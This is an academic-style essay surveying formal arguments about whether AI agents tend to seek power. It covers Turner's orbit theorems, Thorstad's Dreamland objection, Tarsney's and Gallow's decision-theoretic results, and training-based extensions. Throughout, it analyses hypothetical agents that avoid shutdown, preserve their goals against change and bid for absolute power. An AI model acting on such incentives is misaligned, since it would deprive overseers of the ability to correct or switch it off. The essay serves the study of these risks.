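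An example shows how much this matters. The robot presses one of two buttons, A or B, eleven times. On the first press, A shuts it down permanently and B takes it to the Corridor. On each later press, A puts it in the Kitchen and B puts it in the Lab, so it can move freely between the two. After the last press, it stays where it is. The shares below assume that no two possibilities have the same value. The first row also assumes that only the long run counts.

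| What carries the value | Possibilities after powering down | Possibilities after going out | Share of the orbit that favours going out |
|---|---|---|---|
| The final place | 1 | 2 | 2/3 |
| The sequence of places | 1 | 1,024 | 1,024/1,025 |
| The sequence of places and presses | 1,024 | 1,024 | 1/2 |

Turner found the same pattern with an agent that flips pixels in a picture. The incentive to survive is moderate when reward depends on states, extremely strong when value depends on sequences of observations, and absent when those sequences also include the agent's own actions. In the last case, he says, optimal behaviour for a typical goal looks like random twitching.

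Goals over action histories can make any behaviour optimal. A designer who wants the robot to press A, B, B, A can give a reward of 1 if the log begins with those letters and 0 otherwise. It is harder to write a reward on Pac-Man's game screens that makes the player begin by circling the maze anticlockwise, although such rewards exist. Turner uses this contrast to explain why the power-seeking incentive disappears once the reward can depend on the log. There are then as many ways to reward shutting down as staying on.

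### Who chooses the states?

In *MDPs are not subjective*, Turner rejects his earlier view that the theorems rest on subjective modelling choices. Engineers building an agent decide what it receives as input, such as camera images or game screens, and what its outputs do, such as sending a number from 1 to 10 to a motor. These two encodings define the interface between the agent and the world. Turner argues that if the next input depends only on the current input and the latest action, the encodings and the dynamics of the world together fix the MDP, so the modeller has nothing left to choose.

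He applies this to a second form of the objection. In one small environment, "down" leads to one terminal state and "right" gives access to three, so in the long run three-quarters of an orbit with distinct rewards favours "right". A critic might say that the terminal state below is really a million states that look alike to us. If the agent could choose among them, the share for "right" would fall to 3 in 1,000,003. Likewise, the screen after Pac-Man's death might be "5 googolplex" different states. Turner agrees that optimal policies would then tend to make Pac-Man die at once. But he calls the claim that these extra states exist "both falsifiable and false", because anybody can inspect what the agent receives and see no such distinctions in it.

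The same test rules out a log that exists only in the modeller's notebook. If the robot's input doesn't include the log, a reward computed from that input can't depend on it.

The condition on the next input also limits what a modeller may leave out of the state. ofer describes a Pac-Man game in which one ghost moves at random. The player's prospects depend on where the ghost is, so the state must record its position. But then a surviving player can't be sure of ending up in any particular state, and the corollary about single end states no longer applies. If the modeller left the ghost out, the player would again seem able to guarantee a particular end state, but the next state would depend on something the current state omits.

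Another commenter objected that Turner had only moved the choice, since somebody still has to pick the interface. A Pac-Man agent might distinguish just three states, the start, death and survival, and then neither death nor survival would lead to more end states than the other. Turner accepted that many architectures are possible. He argued that a forecast should combine the known dynamics with beliefs about which architecture people will build and which rewards they will give it, and that these are beliefs about facts. This answers the charge of subjectivity, but it also means that nobody can infer the incentive from the physical situation alone.

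Turner and ofer then discussed a chatbot that sells things. An episode is one conversation, and the state is all the text so far. If that text includes messages the chatbot sends after the customer has closed the window, the customer can't reduce the chatbot's options, so the graph is a regular tree and POWER is equal across the branches. Turner agreed and saw no difficulty. An agent that only puts a string in slot t at time t always has the same number of strings to choose from, so most reward functions do not favour any particular string.

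ofer made the world bigger. Let the state record the position of every atom on a planet like Earth, where the agent's strings simply appear. One string might trick the customer into starting a program that takes over most of the world's computers, and an agent rewarded for the customer's payments might choose it. Turner answered that this was a single reward function, whereas instrumental convergence is a claim about most of them. If every sequence of strings produces its own arrangement of atoms, the graph is the same tree as before, and relabelling turns any branch into any other.

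By this point, ofer and Turner agreed on the mathematics. ofer still objected that nobody will build an AI whose goal is drawn uniformly from all reward functions over atoms. Goals with short descriptions are more likely, and adding a harmless log to the world shouldn't change what agents with such goals do. Turner agreed that the goals people give to agents are structured, and said he would still expect instrumental convergence among them, at least as a first approximation. That expectation, however, rests on a view about goals, and the orbit count for the full description of the world no longer supports it.

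They also disagreed about how often the state of the world already records past actions. Turner found the action log strange because it keeps recording an agent's choices after the agent has been blown up, which a security camera would not do. ofer replied that in any deterministic world with reversible dynamics, the present state already reveals all past actions, except where two actions had the same effect. That exception covers a robot that is truly off, because none of its actions do anything, but not a robot locked in a box, which can still wave its arm. The boxed robot has lost its influence on the outside world but still has plenty of options inside, much like the agent in Thorstad's example.

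### Dreamland

Thorstad starts with the eight-state environment in which the agent can shut down, enter a room on the left or enter a room on the right. He replaces the shutdown state with a network of states he calls Dreamland. The agent can move from any Dreamland state to any other in one step, but it can never leave Dreamland. Each Dreamland state stands for a harmless internal process, such as counting sheep.

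If Dreamland is large enough, it contains a copy of everything the agent could do in either room. The theorem then implies that at every discount rate, at least as many members of each orbit favour Dreamland over a room as favour the room over Dreamland. Three connected states are enough if the agent can stay in each of them, because the room on the right has only an entrance and two states where the agent can stay. With 36 states, Dreamland contains nine separate copies of everything the agent could do for ever in the two rooms together. By Turner and Tadepalli's stronger result, entering Dreamland is then average-optimal for at least nine-tenths of every orbit.

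Turner's reply about encodings doesn't answer the Dreamland example. The million copies of a terminal state were only a way of describing what the agent's input showed as a single state. Dreamland is a proposal to build something, and if engineers built it and the agent's input distinguished its states, the theorem would apply as usual.

In *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad (2024) gives Turner and colleagues two possible responses. The first is to accept that most agents would enter Dreamland and stay there. Designers who can't get an agent to shut down could then remove the danger by telling it about Dreamland. Thorstad calls this a failure of "threat durability", because a threat that a simple technical change can remove gives little reason to expect a catastrophe.

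Alternatively, they can say that a sophisticated agent would see that all these states are much the same and value them about equally. Thorstad is quite sympathetic to this response, but he thinks accepting it means giving up the counting argument. If an agent treats a thousand sheep-counting states much as it would treat one shutdown state, we can't infer much about whether it will avoid shutdown just from the fact that shutdown is one state.

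For this fix to work, the designers would have to keep Dreamland's entrance closed until they want the robot off, because a robot that prefers Dreamland to staying on will also prefer it to cleaning when they want it to clean. They would also have to make sure that the robot can't count sheep anywhere else. Suppose Dreamland replaces Off at the Dock and has a thousand states, one for each number of sheep. If the robot can also keep any of those numbers in memory while it stands in the Kitchen or the Lab, going out gives access to two thousand ends. Going out is then better in the long run for two-thirds of the reward functions in an orbit with distinct rewards, as it was when Off was a single state. Most reward functions favour Dreamland only if it offers more variety than the rest of the world, including whatever the agent can do inside its own memory.

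Thorstad's other alternative is harder to answer, though some counting is still possible. Suppose Dreamland has ten states and again replaces Off at the Dock. The long-run count then depends on which states can have different rewards.

| What has its own reward | Ends in Dreamland | Ends after going out | Share of the orbit that favours going out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every state | 10 | 2 | 1/6 |
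| The Kitchen, the Lab, and Dreamland as a whole | 1 | 2 | 2/3 |
| Dreamland as a whole, and the two rooms as a whole | 1 | 1 | 1/2 |

A defender of the theorems can insist on the middle row, where the original result returns. But they must then argue that an agent would care about the difference between a kitchen and a laboratory but not between 41 sheep and 42. That may well be true of most agents that people would build, but it is a claim about what agents value, and it must be established before the count.

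### From staying on to taking over

Thorstad separately objects to what he calls premise shifting. The argument that AI poses an existential risk depends on a strong premise, which he calls Catastrophic Goal Pursuit: that a wide range of intelligent agents would pursue some values so far that success would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity. He thinks the theorems most naturally support a different premise, that an agent already pursuing such goals would resist being switched off. That helps to answer people who think we could always switch an AI off, but it doesn't show that agents would have such goals to begin with.

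Thorstad considers two ways to bridge the gap. One is that an agent that wants to keep its options open will take all the resources it can, both to widen its choices and to stop people from narrowing them. In response, he cites the philosopher Dmitri Gallow, who also finds that superintelligent agents may tend to preserve options. But Gallow argues that disempowering people could close some options off, for example by leaving fewer agents to interact with. Even an agent that values options might not value them enough to cause a catastrophe. Money would serve many of Thorstad's own goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law.

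The argument also relies on the word "power". But as Thorstad points out, an agent that seeks POWER may be seeking the best position from which to benefit humanity, drink green tea or save the whales.

The complaint leaves the theorem intact, and Turner and colleagues present the step from avoiding shutdown to accumulating resources as a conjecture. Thorstad is right that any argument about catastrophe depends mostly on that conjecture. The bank example needs some care, however, because the reward function in an MDP represents everything the agent cares about, including any scruples about robbery. When most reward functions favour going out, they favour it with those scruples already counted. For optimal agents, the theorem therefore covers what the agent does as well as what would be useful to it. But it doesn't show how far the agent will go. Going out to the Kitchen and seizing the whole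 building might both be better than powering down, and the comparison with Off gives no reason to expect one more than the other.

### Whose values could easily have been different?

Thorstad's example of why orbit counts are motivationally inert is set in the eight-state environment. The agent values shutdown at 3, the two inner states of the left room at 2 each, the two inner states of the right room at 1 each, and the start and the two entrances at 0. If we swap the value of shutdown with that of one state on the right, the agent goes right. If we swap it with that of the left-hand state where the agent can stay, the agent goes left.

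These eight values can be arranged in 1,680 ways. In the long run, shutdown is strictly best under 321 of them, staying on is strictly better under 1,210, and the two tie under 149. Arrangements that favor staying on therefore outnumber those that favor shutdown by a little under four to one, which is above the three to one that Turner and Tadepalli's result guarantees. These counts do not affect an agent with the original values.

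Thorstad also considers a more plausible reading, in which the count is a tool for an observer. On this reading, an agent that accepts shutdown does so by luck, because slightly different training could easily have given it one of the other arrangements. People who train many such agents should therefore expect many of them to avoid shutdown.

Thorstad answers with an analogy. He can help an old lady across the street, which he values at 1, or rob her, which he values at −100. Swapping the two values gives someone who likes robbery and hates helping, but it doesn't follow that Thorstad could easily have been that person. If we add blackmail at −150 and murder at −500, some crime is the best choice in 18 of the 24 ways to arrange the four values, compared with one of two before. Yet the longer list of crimes hardly raises the chance that he would grow up to commit one.

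Turner and colleagues anticipated part of this in their caveat about equal counting. Where their conditions hold, they expect an arbitrary reward function to favour seeking power "in the absence of prior information", and they count designers' efforts to specify a good reward function as prior information. They suggest that designers may find this hard. Thorstad replies that the difficulty "must be argued for, not assumed", and that without such an argument the theorems show at most that designers should use some judgment.

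The designers' judgment can be weighed against the count. Suppose that an orbit contains n reward functions that favour staying on for each one that favours shutdown. Suppose also that designers are q times as likely to end up with any given reward function that favours shutdown as with any given one that favours staying on. Leaving ties aside, the agent accepts shutdown with probability q/(q + n). At the Dock, n is 2 in the long run, so designers with q = 10 would get an agent that accepts shutdown with probability 10/12. If n were 999, the same designers would succeed only about 1% of the time.

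A large n would thus be strong evidence if q stayed fixed, but q can rise with n, as it does in the example of the old lady. Adding blackmail and murder to robbery raises n from 1 to 3, but an upbringing that rules out robbery also rules out the other two, so the probability stays about the same. Dreamland and the action log also make n unreliable, because each changes it enormously without changing anything that most people would want an agent to care about.

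Another way to replace equal counting is to give more weight to reward functions with shorter descriptions. In one online discussion, a commenter suggested that the result would largely survive, because each reward function that favours shutdown has N permuted versions that don't, and describing a permuted version takes only slightly more text than describing the original. But ofer pointed out a flaw. If each extra bit of description halves the weight, specifying one of the N versions takes about log₂ N bits, which divides its weight by N. Together, the N versions weigh no more than the original. The description must also specify the environment and the rule for permuting it. If that takes 100 bits, the total weight that the proof guarantees for the N versions is less than 10⁻³⁰ of the original's. The commenter withdrew the claim. The permutation argument therefore can't settle whether simple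 goals favour shutdown or staying on. They may still favour staying on, since many simple goals that do so are not permuted versions of anything.

The most promising defence is to base rewards on features of the world instead of state labels. Trained agents probably come to value such features, for example clean floors or satisfied customers, and a feature keeps its value however a modeller labels the states. Suppose a switched-off robot scores 0, and a robot that stays on can permanently bring about one of k features. If each feature's weight is independent and equally likely to be positive or negative, shutdown is best only when all k weights are negative, which has probability 1/2ᵏ. That is 1/4 for two features and about one in a thousand for ten. Adding an action log doesn't change this probability, and neither does adding a Dreamland whose states have none of the features.

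This version keeps the idea that more options make staying on more attractive, but it depends on the assumptions about the weights. If training also gives the robot a strong preference for stopping when somebody asks it to, that one weight can outweigh the other ten. Thorstad expects a superintelligent agent to learn at least that much, because it could conclude from far from perfect training data that switching itself off is better than disempowering humanity. His evidence is that current language models already give sensible moral answers, but this shows that they understand the reasons, not that they would act on them. Turner and colleagues' model can't show whether training would produce such a strong preference, because it takes the reward function as given and contains no training process.

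## Choices between gambles: what remains without discounting or state rewards

Keeping options open is an advantage in ordinary decision trees as well as in MDPs, even though decision trees have no discount rate and the agent cares only about the final outcome. If the robot at the Dock cares only about where it ends up, going out is best under two-thirds of its possible preference orderings, however long the Corridor is. This is the same fraction as in the long-run count. The comparison is more complicated when outcomes depend on chance, because having more options must then mean having a wider set of gambles to choose from.

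Christian Tarsney's *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* covers this more general case. His decision trees contain choices, chance events with fixed probabilities, and at least three possible final outcomes. A strategy specifies what the agent does at every choice, possibly at random, and so fixes the probability of each outcome. These probabilities make up a gamble, and the agent picks the strategy whose gamble has the highest expected utility. The value of a branch therefore depends only on the set of gambles it makes available.

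Utilities run from 0 to 1. Tarsney calls a utility function "randomly generated" if it comes from a distribution that is symmetric, regular and almost surely non-uniform. Symmetric means that permuting the utilities among the outcomes doesn't change their probability. Regular means that every region of utility functions with positive volume has some probability. Almost surely non-uniform means that the probability that the agent likes all outcomes equally is zero. The utilities need not be independent. Symmetry serves the same purpose as orbits, since it gives every member of an orbit equal weight.

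The agent now chooses between two branches, one of which offers more power. Power is weakly convergent if a random agent is at least as likely to take that branch as the other, strictly convergent if it is more likely to take it, and absolutely convergent if it takes it with probability 1. Each claim must hold for every distribution that meets the three conditions.

### Four definitions of power

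Tarsney gives four definitions of what it means for one branch to offer strictly more power than another.

| Definition | What the more powerful branch offers | Strongest convergence proved |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusion | Every gamble the other branch offers, and at least one more | Strict |
| Interiority | Every gamble the other branch offers, and every small variation on those gambles | Absolute |
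| Permuted inclusion | As for inclusion, after relabelling the outcomes | Weak |
| Permuted interiority | As for interiority, after relabelling the outcomes | Strict |

If the larger branch includes every gamble on the smaller one, an agent does at least as well by taking the larger branch. Some utility functions make one of the extra gambles strictly better than anything on the smaller branch, and regularity ensures that those functions have positive probability. The remaining agents are indifferent and choose at random, so the larger branch is more likely to be chosen.

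Under interiority, every agent with any preferences chooses the larger branch instead of being indifferent. Moving a little probability from an outcome the agent likes less to one it likes more would improve on the smaller branch's best gamble, and the larger branch offers that improved gamble. Tarsney suggests that money, energy or computing power might widen an agent's choices in this way, though he acknowledges that this is an idealisation. A smaller branch that leads to one certain outcome can never satisfy interiority, because that outcome already has a probability of 1, which cannot be raised.

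Survival fits the first definition. A destroyed agent can't affect anything, so its only remaining gamble is whatever the world does without it. Tarsney argues that a surviving agent could get roughly the same gamble by doing nothing. If so, survival includes everything that destruction offers, and a random agent is more likely to choose survival. Free information also fits the definition, because an agent can always ignore what it learns. But the argument about survival assumes that an idle agent and a destroyed one leave the world in the same condition. The robot at the Dock doesn't meet this assumption because it can never bring about Off once it goes out, so comparing its two branches requires relabelling.

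Relabelling weakens the result, as Tarsney shows with a tree over three outcomes. Going up leads to one gamble, and going down leads to a choice between two gambles.

| Gamble | Outcome 1 | Outcome 2 | Outcome 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/6 |
| Down, first gamble | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/6 |
| Down, second gamble | 1/6 | 2/3 | 1/6 |

Swapping outcomes 1 and 2 turns the upper gamble into the first lower gamble, so the lower branch contains a relabelled copy of the upper branch plus a second gamble. But outcome 3 has the same probability in every gamble, so only an agent's preference between outcomes 1 and 2 matters. An agent that prefers outcome 1 goes up, and one that prefers outcome 2 goes down and takes the second gamble. A random agent is equally likely to go up or down. The second gamble benefits only agents that would have gone down without it.

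This failure depends on the two branches sharing their outcomes. If the lower branch led to three other outcomes, some agents would rank the upper gamble above the first lower gamble but below the second, and the extra gamble would change their choice. Turner and colleagues exclude this overlap by requiring that the agent can reach the relevant states only through the action in question. Permuted interiority instead handles overlap by ensuring that an agent nearly indifferent between a branch and its relabelled copy can always find a small variation on the larger branch that makes it prefer that branch.

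Both permuted definitions need a restriction that Tarsney leaves out. Suppose one branch leads to a gamble with probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 for outcomes 1, 2 and 3, and the other to a gamble with probabilities 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2. Each is a relabelled version of the other, so weak convergence would require an even split. Now imagine a population of agents that each want exactly one outcome, with a third wanting each. Those that want outcome 1 choose the first gamble, while those that want outcome 2 or 3 choose the second, which therefore wins by two to one. (This population breaks the regularity condition, but regular distributions can come as close to it as one likes.)

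The relabelling in this example moves three outcomes in a cycle. Turner and colleagues allow only swaps of pairs when they define a copy, which makes the argument work. Swapping the same pairs twice restores the original labels, so each utility function that favours one gamble has a partner that favours the other. The last two rows of the table of definitions hold for relabellings that only swap pairs, but not for all relabellings.

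### Removing one outcome or boosting another

None of the four definitions ranks every pair of branches. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking could be even weakly convergent without further assumptions about the agent's goals. His proof uses a tree in which one branch lets the agent remove any one outcome and face equal chances of the rest, and the other lets it make any one outcome three times as likely as each of the others.

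With four outcomes, removing one leaves the other three with probability 1/3 each. Boosting one gives it probability 1/2 and leaves the others with 1/6 each. Tarsney compares an "easy to please" agent, which rates one outcome at 0 and the rest at 1, with a "hard to please" agent, which rates one outcome at 1 and the rest at 0.

| Agent | Expected utility of removing | Expected utility of boosting |
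|---|---|---|
| Easy to please | 1 | 5/6 |
| Hard to please | 1/3 | 1/2 |

The easy-to-please agent removes the only bad outcome, and the hard-to-please agent boosts the only good one. Permuting an agent's utilities changes which outcome it picks, but not whether it removes or boosts, because both branches are symmetric across outcomes. Removing is therefore better under every utility function in the first agent's orbit, and boosting is better under every one in the second's.

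For four outcomes, removing is better whenever the sum of the two middle utilities is greater than the sum of the highest and lowest. If the utilities are independent uniform draws, this happens exactly half the time. A distribution with more easy-to-please agents favours removing, and one with more hard-to-please agents favours boosting. The symmetry of the distribution alone therefore doesn't determine which branch a random agent is more likely to take.

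Tarsney's theorem rules out, as a general predictor, one numerical measure of power that might have avoided this: the highest probability the agent can give to an event, averaged over all events. POWER also ranks all states, but only after somebody has chosen a distribution of rewards.

### A tendency without any difference in power

In the bandit with sure outcomes, every answer was equally likely to be best. Replacing one answer with a gamble breaks this symmetry. Suppose four outcomes have independent uniform utilities, and the agent chooses once between outcome 1 for certain, outcome 2 for certain, and an even gamble between outcomes 3 and 4.

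The gamble's expected utility, G, is the average of two uniform draws. Given G, each sure outcome is worth less than G with probability G, so the gamble beats both with probability G². G has mean 1/2 and variance 1/24, so the average of G² is 1/4 + 1/24 = 7/24. The two sure outcomes split the remaining 17/24 equally, so each is best with probability 17/48.

| Option | Best | In the middle | Worst |
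|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome 1 for certain | 17/48 | 14/48 | 17/48 |
| Outcome 2 for certain | 17/48 | 14/48 | 17/48 |
| Even gamble on outcomes 3 and 4 | 14/48 | 20/48 | 14/48 |

The agent has nothing left to decide after any of the three actions, and all three have the same average utility, 1/2, so no action gives it more POWER than another. But the gamble is less likely to be optimal than either sure outcome. Its utility is the average of two utilities, which tends to be middling and so is less often the best or the worst of the three. The effect disappears when the gamble is compared with only one sure outcome, which it beats with probability 1/2.

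Spreading the gamble over more outcomes strengthens the tendency, up to a limit. An even gamble over k outcomes is best with probability 1/4 + 1/(12k), which falls from 1/3 when k = 1 (a sure outcome) towards 1/4 as k grows. It can't fall below 1/4, because even a gamble that is always worth 1/2 is best when both sure outcomes are worth less than 1/2, which happens with probability 1/4.

The tendency also depends on the distribution of utilities. Among agents that want exactly one of the four outcomes, half want outcome 3 or 4 and take the gamble, while a quarter take each sure outcome. Symmetry alone therefore doesn't determine the 7/24 figure, so an orbit count could not have produced it.

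The same options can also form a two-step tree, in which the agent first either takes the gamble or keeps a later choice between outcomes 1 and 2. The branch with the later choice is better with probability 17/24. If a third sure outcome replaced the gamble, that probability would still be 16/24, so most of the branch's advantage comes from having a choice. The remaining 1/24 comes from avoiding chance.

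### Gallow's three tendencies

Gallow (2024) proves a more general version of this result in *Instrumental Divergence*. He imagines a superintelligent agent, Sia, whose desires are drawn at random. He assumes that all possible worlds satisfy Sia equally well on average, the distribution for each world is symmetric around that average, and the distributions are independent. These assumptions are stronger than Tarsney's and exclude populations made up mostly of hard-to-please agents.

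Sia is then equally likely to prefer either of two one-off acts, whatever the probabilities of their consequences. With three or more acts, and desires drawn from the same normal distribution, Sia is more likely to choose acts that leave less to chance. Gallow measures how little an act leaves to chance by the square root of the sum of the squared probabilities of its possible consequences, which is 1 for a sure outcome and about 0.71 for an even gamble over two. The even gamble in the previous example is best about 30% of the time with normal utilities, compared with 29% with uniform ones.

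These results apply to what Gallow calls "grand world" decisions, where the description of each outcome includes which act Sia chose, so two acts never lead to the same outcome. Sia may care about the difference. Someone who wants to calculate the digits of π may mind being interrupted to seize resources, even if the interruption would allow more digits later. In a "small world" decision, different acts can lead to the same outcome, and a gamble can never be strictly the best choice if each of its outcomes is also available for certain.

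This distinction affects the argument about survival because, in a grand world decision, doing nothing after choosing to survive is a different outcome from being destroyed. Survival therefore doesn't include the gamble that destruction offers. Neither inclusion nor interiority can apply to branches whose outcomes never overlap. Tarsney acknowledges that he hasn't considered agents with preferences about their own actions. He thinks that allowing such preferences would rule out absolute convergence but might leave the weaker kinds intact, since an observer who knows nothing about an agent has no more reason to expect an aversion to seeking power than an attraction to it.

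The second tendency is towards choices that leave more choices for later. Gallow describes a game in which Sia sees a new prize each day and can take it, which ends the game, or wait. With five prizes and independent desires, the first prize is the best of the five with probability 1/5, so Sia waits with probability 4/5. Taking the first prize closes off the other four, as powering down closes off the two rooms, but this game has no penalty for waiting and no discount rate.

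Sia also tends to preserve its desires. In Gallow's example, Sia can keep its desires and later choose between a and b, or change them so that it will choose a. Even if Sia cares which desires it has, changing them leads to one possible result, while keeping them leaves two. If the values of these three results are drawn independently from one continuous distribution, keeping its desires is best with probability 2/3. The long-run count is the same in the Dock example, where powering down takes the place of changing desires.

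The calculation assumes that Sia judges the change by the desires it has beforehand. In *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) dispute the general claim that instrumentally rational agents should preserve their goals. They argue that an agent that abandons a goal is not failing to pursue a goal it has, because it no longer has that goal.

### Why Gallow thinks the tendencies are weak

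Gallow finds no similar tendency towards gathering resources, improving technology or enhancing one's own intelligence. Being a billionaire would help him pursue many of his ends, but he isn't likely to try to become one, because it would take time and he might fail. Becoming more intelligent might even go against the first tendency, since Sia can't easily predict what it would then choose.

An act can be more likely than its rivals without being likely, as with going right in the eight-state environment. Gallow gives the analogy of people asked to name a number between one and a billion, who favour round numbers but hardly ever say 500,000,000.

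Keeping more choices open is also different from staying alive. In Gallow's example, Sia faces a repeated game of Russian roulette. It can take a safe option that ends the game, or play and, if it survives, face the same choice again. Most plans begin by playing, so if all plans are equally likely, Sia will probably play.

A version with one round shows that the effect doesn't depend on counting plans. Suppose that playing kills Sia with probability 1/6 and otherwise lets it choose between two prizes, while the safe option gives it one different prize. If the utilities of the prizes and of death are independent and uniform on [0,1], playing is best with probability 1/12 + (5/6)(2/3) = 23/36, or 64%. Part of this advantage comes from giving death the same utility distribution as the prizes, but the choice between prizes is enough to favor playing. Even if death always has utility 0, playing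 is best with probability 5/9.

The tendencies also don't clearly favour getting rid of people. Gallow points out that a plan to eliminate humanity might close off choices and could also leave a great deal to chance, because it would depend on how people responded. In an online discussion of a draft, Gallow wrote that the tendencies can conflict and that he had no idea which would be stronger in a commenter's example. Another commenter expected most random agents to gather power early and use it later, but Gallow replied that he was not at all confident about that.

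Suppose Sia can take one of two sure outcomes now, or wait and choose between two even gambles. All the outcomes are different, and their utilities are independent and uniformly distributed. If each gamble covers two outcomes, waiting is best with probability 0.41, so the benefit of the extra choice outweighs the drawback of having to gamble. If each gamble covers ten, the probability falls to 0.31, and each sure outcome is more likely to be best than waiting is.

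### When the agent could control almost everything

Tarsney accepts that real options often can't be ranked by power, but argues that his results are more informative about agents with a good chance of absolute power. He defines absolute power as the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. An agent with absolute power can choose any possible gamble, so we can compare it with a less powerful agent without relabelling. Near-absolute power is almost as attractive, because a small change in the available gambles changes their expected utility only slightly.

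Such an agent may also take risks to get there. Tarsney says the most interesting question is how often a random agent would seek power when its chance of success is limited and failure is costly, but he leaves the calculation to future work because it requires a specific distribution of utilities. Suppose each outcome's utility is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, and there are so many outcomes that the best is worth almost 1. The agent can already bring about any of k outcomes for certain. It can instead bid for absolute power, which succeeds with probability p and otherwise leads to an outcome worth 0. The bid is worth almost p, so the agent makes it if all k of its current options are worth less than that, which happens with probability of about pᵏ.

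| Outcomes already available | p = 0.99 | p = 0.9 | p = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 0.95 | 0.59 | 0.03 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.35 | 0.001 |

An agent with no other options makes a bid for power half the time, even when the bid is as likely to fail as to succeed. An agent with ten options almost never does at those odds, because one of the ten is probably good enough already. Tarsney similarly suggests that convergence may reveal little about what future agents will do if they live in a world like ours, where pursuing absolute power is risky and even the most powerful people can't hope to come close to it.

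Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, replying to critics of their work on how humanity might survive AI, consider it unsettled how strong these arguments are, and cite both Gallow and Tarsney. They suggest that assuming more about the environment could strengthen the results. For example, people might constantly replace AI systems and frustrate most of their goals. In the table, such conditions would move an agent towards the top row, where even a risky bid looks attractive.

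One agent can have absolute power without disempowering others. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza. They all want mushrooms and green peppers, but each would give way if anyone suggested something else. Each can therefore bring about any order with certainty, so they all have absolute power at once. When agents want different things and won't give way, one agent's power must come at least partly at the expense of another's. Tarsney leaves open when seeking power would lead an agent to disempower others.

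## Agents produced by training: Montezuma's Revenge and a new chance to shut down

The agents discussed so far always carry out the best plan for their goal. Trained agents often don't. Engineers choose a reward function rather than writing in a goal directly, and an algorithm adjusts the agent's neural network in response to the rewards. Turner and Tadepalli extend the counting argument to this case by replacing optimality with retargetability. In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, Krakovna and Kramar (2023) ask what a trained agent would do in a new situation where it can shut down or carry on.

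### Bad choosers avoid the ghost too

In the first-move example, four separate swaps gave a factor of four. In general, a procedure is n-fold retargetable from death to survival if n permutations each turn any parameter setting that favours death into one that favours survival. Every permuted setting must be in the set under consideration, and two different permutations must never produce the same setting, even when applied to different settings. Each setting that favours death then corresponds to n settings that favour survival, none of them shared with another death-favouring setting, so settings that favour survival outnumber those that favour death by at least n to one in every orbit.

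Nothing in this argument requires the agent to choose well. Take the three Pac-Man outcomes again, with the rewards 10, 5 and 0 in each of the six possible orders, and compare four ways of choosing:

| The agent picks | Survival more likely | Equally likely | Death more likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| The outcome with the highest reward | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| The outcome with the lowest reward | 4 | 0 | 2 |
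| Each outcome with probability proportional to e^reward | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| At random among outcomes worth at least 3 | 2 | 4 | 0 |

An agent that minimises reward avoids the ghost as often as one that maximises reward. The agent in the last row, a "satisficer", never favours death, because whenever death is good enough, one of the two fruits is too. Turner and Tadepalli prove the same kind of result for any procedure whose choice depends only on the expected utilities of the available options.

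For a learned agent, retargetability is a property of the training process, which takes in a reward function and produces a policy. Once training is over, changing the reward function no longer changes the policy. Applying the theorem therefore requires knowing what policy the same training process would have produced with a different reward function.

### Leaving the first room

*Montezuma's Revenge* starts in a room that contains a key. The rooms beyond it contain items such as swords, torches and amulets. Suppose the agent acts for 1,000 steps and its reward depends only on the last screen it sees. Turner and Tadepalli divide the possible last screens into two groups. The first contains the screens that can appear only if the agent has left the first room, and the second contains the rest. They argue that the first group is far larger, because leaving opens up more rooms, more scores and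 more combinations of items. If it is at least n times as large, then in every orbit at least n times as many reward functions favour leaving as favour staying. For example, with a million screens in the first group and 2,000 in the second, n would be 500.

Turner and Tadepalli don't count the screens, and they describe the analysis in their main text as semi-formal. In their appendix, they prove the step from the number of screens to the number of reward functions, but they assume the difference in size between the two groups of screens. A player who leaves and comes back may end on a screen that was also available without leaving. Turner and Tadepalli put that screen in the second group, so the count can only understate how often the agent leaves.

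Leaving the room need not close off any options, because the player can come back. The deadline does close off options, since a player still in the first room at step 990 can no longer reach most of the screens outside. Without a deadline, an agent that weighs only the long run could put off leaving for any number of steps, like the robot in the three rooms with open doors.

Designers seldom give each screen its own reward. Turner and Tadepalli also consider a reward that adds up a fixed value for each item in the player's final inventory, so it depends only on the values of the key, sword, torch and amulet. A player who stays in the first room can finish with the key or nothing, while one who leaves can finish with only a sword, only a torch or only an amulet. Swapping the key's value with each of the other three gives a factor of three, so leaving is at least as likely as staying for at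 least three-quarters of every orbit.

This guarantee is much weaker than the one based on screens, but it is harder to manipulate, because adding an action log to the screen would multiply the number of screens without adding a fifth kind of item. The true share can be higher than three-quarters. If all four values are positive and the player can finish with both a sword and a key, leaving is always best, because the two together are worth more than the key alone.

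A trained agent may not learn to leave the first room. In published tests, the deep Q-network (DQN), an early deep reinforcement learning algorithm, scored zero in this game and never picked up the first key. If only items gave reward, DQN would receive no reward during training, whatever each item was worth. Swapping the values of the key and the sword would therefore produce the same policy, which stays in the first room. DQN is not retargetable away from the room and shows no tendency to leave it, even though leaving is optimal for most of these reward functions.

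Go-Explore, a later algorithm that records how to return to places it has found and explores from there, solved the game. Turner and Tadepalli expect it to be far more retargetable than DQN. It can find the sword and learn how to reach it, so raising the sword's value would make it leave the room. They infer DQN's behaviour from its published scores and Go-Explore's from its ability to explore, and did not train either on permuted rewards. They also exclude the reward function that is zero everywhere, since permuting it changes nothing and a learner without reward tends to stay where it starts.

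From these cases they speculate that better training methods will generally be more retargetable, and that sufficiently advanced ones will tend to produce agents that seek power. In 2022 they said existing reinforcement learning agents were harmless because they lacked skill. An agent that can't learn the long sequence of actions needed to stay on against its designers' wishes won't stay on, even if its reward function favours staying on. But exploration only makes behaviour in training sensitive to the reward, so predicting what an agent does elsewhere also requires knowing what it learned.

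### The goals that fit the training

In the video game CoinRun, the player earns its reward by reaching a coin, which was always at the end of the level during training. When researchers moved the coin, their trained agent ignored it and ran to the end. Its behavior in training had been consistent with either goal, reaching the coin or reaching the end.

Krakovna and Kramar define the training-compatible goal set as all reward functions for which the agent's action in each state it visited during training is the best one. They assume that the agent learns one goal from this set, with each equally likely.

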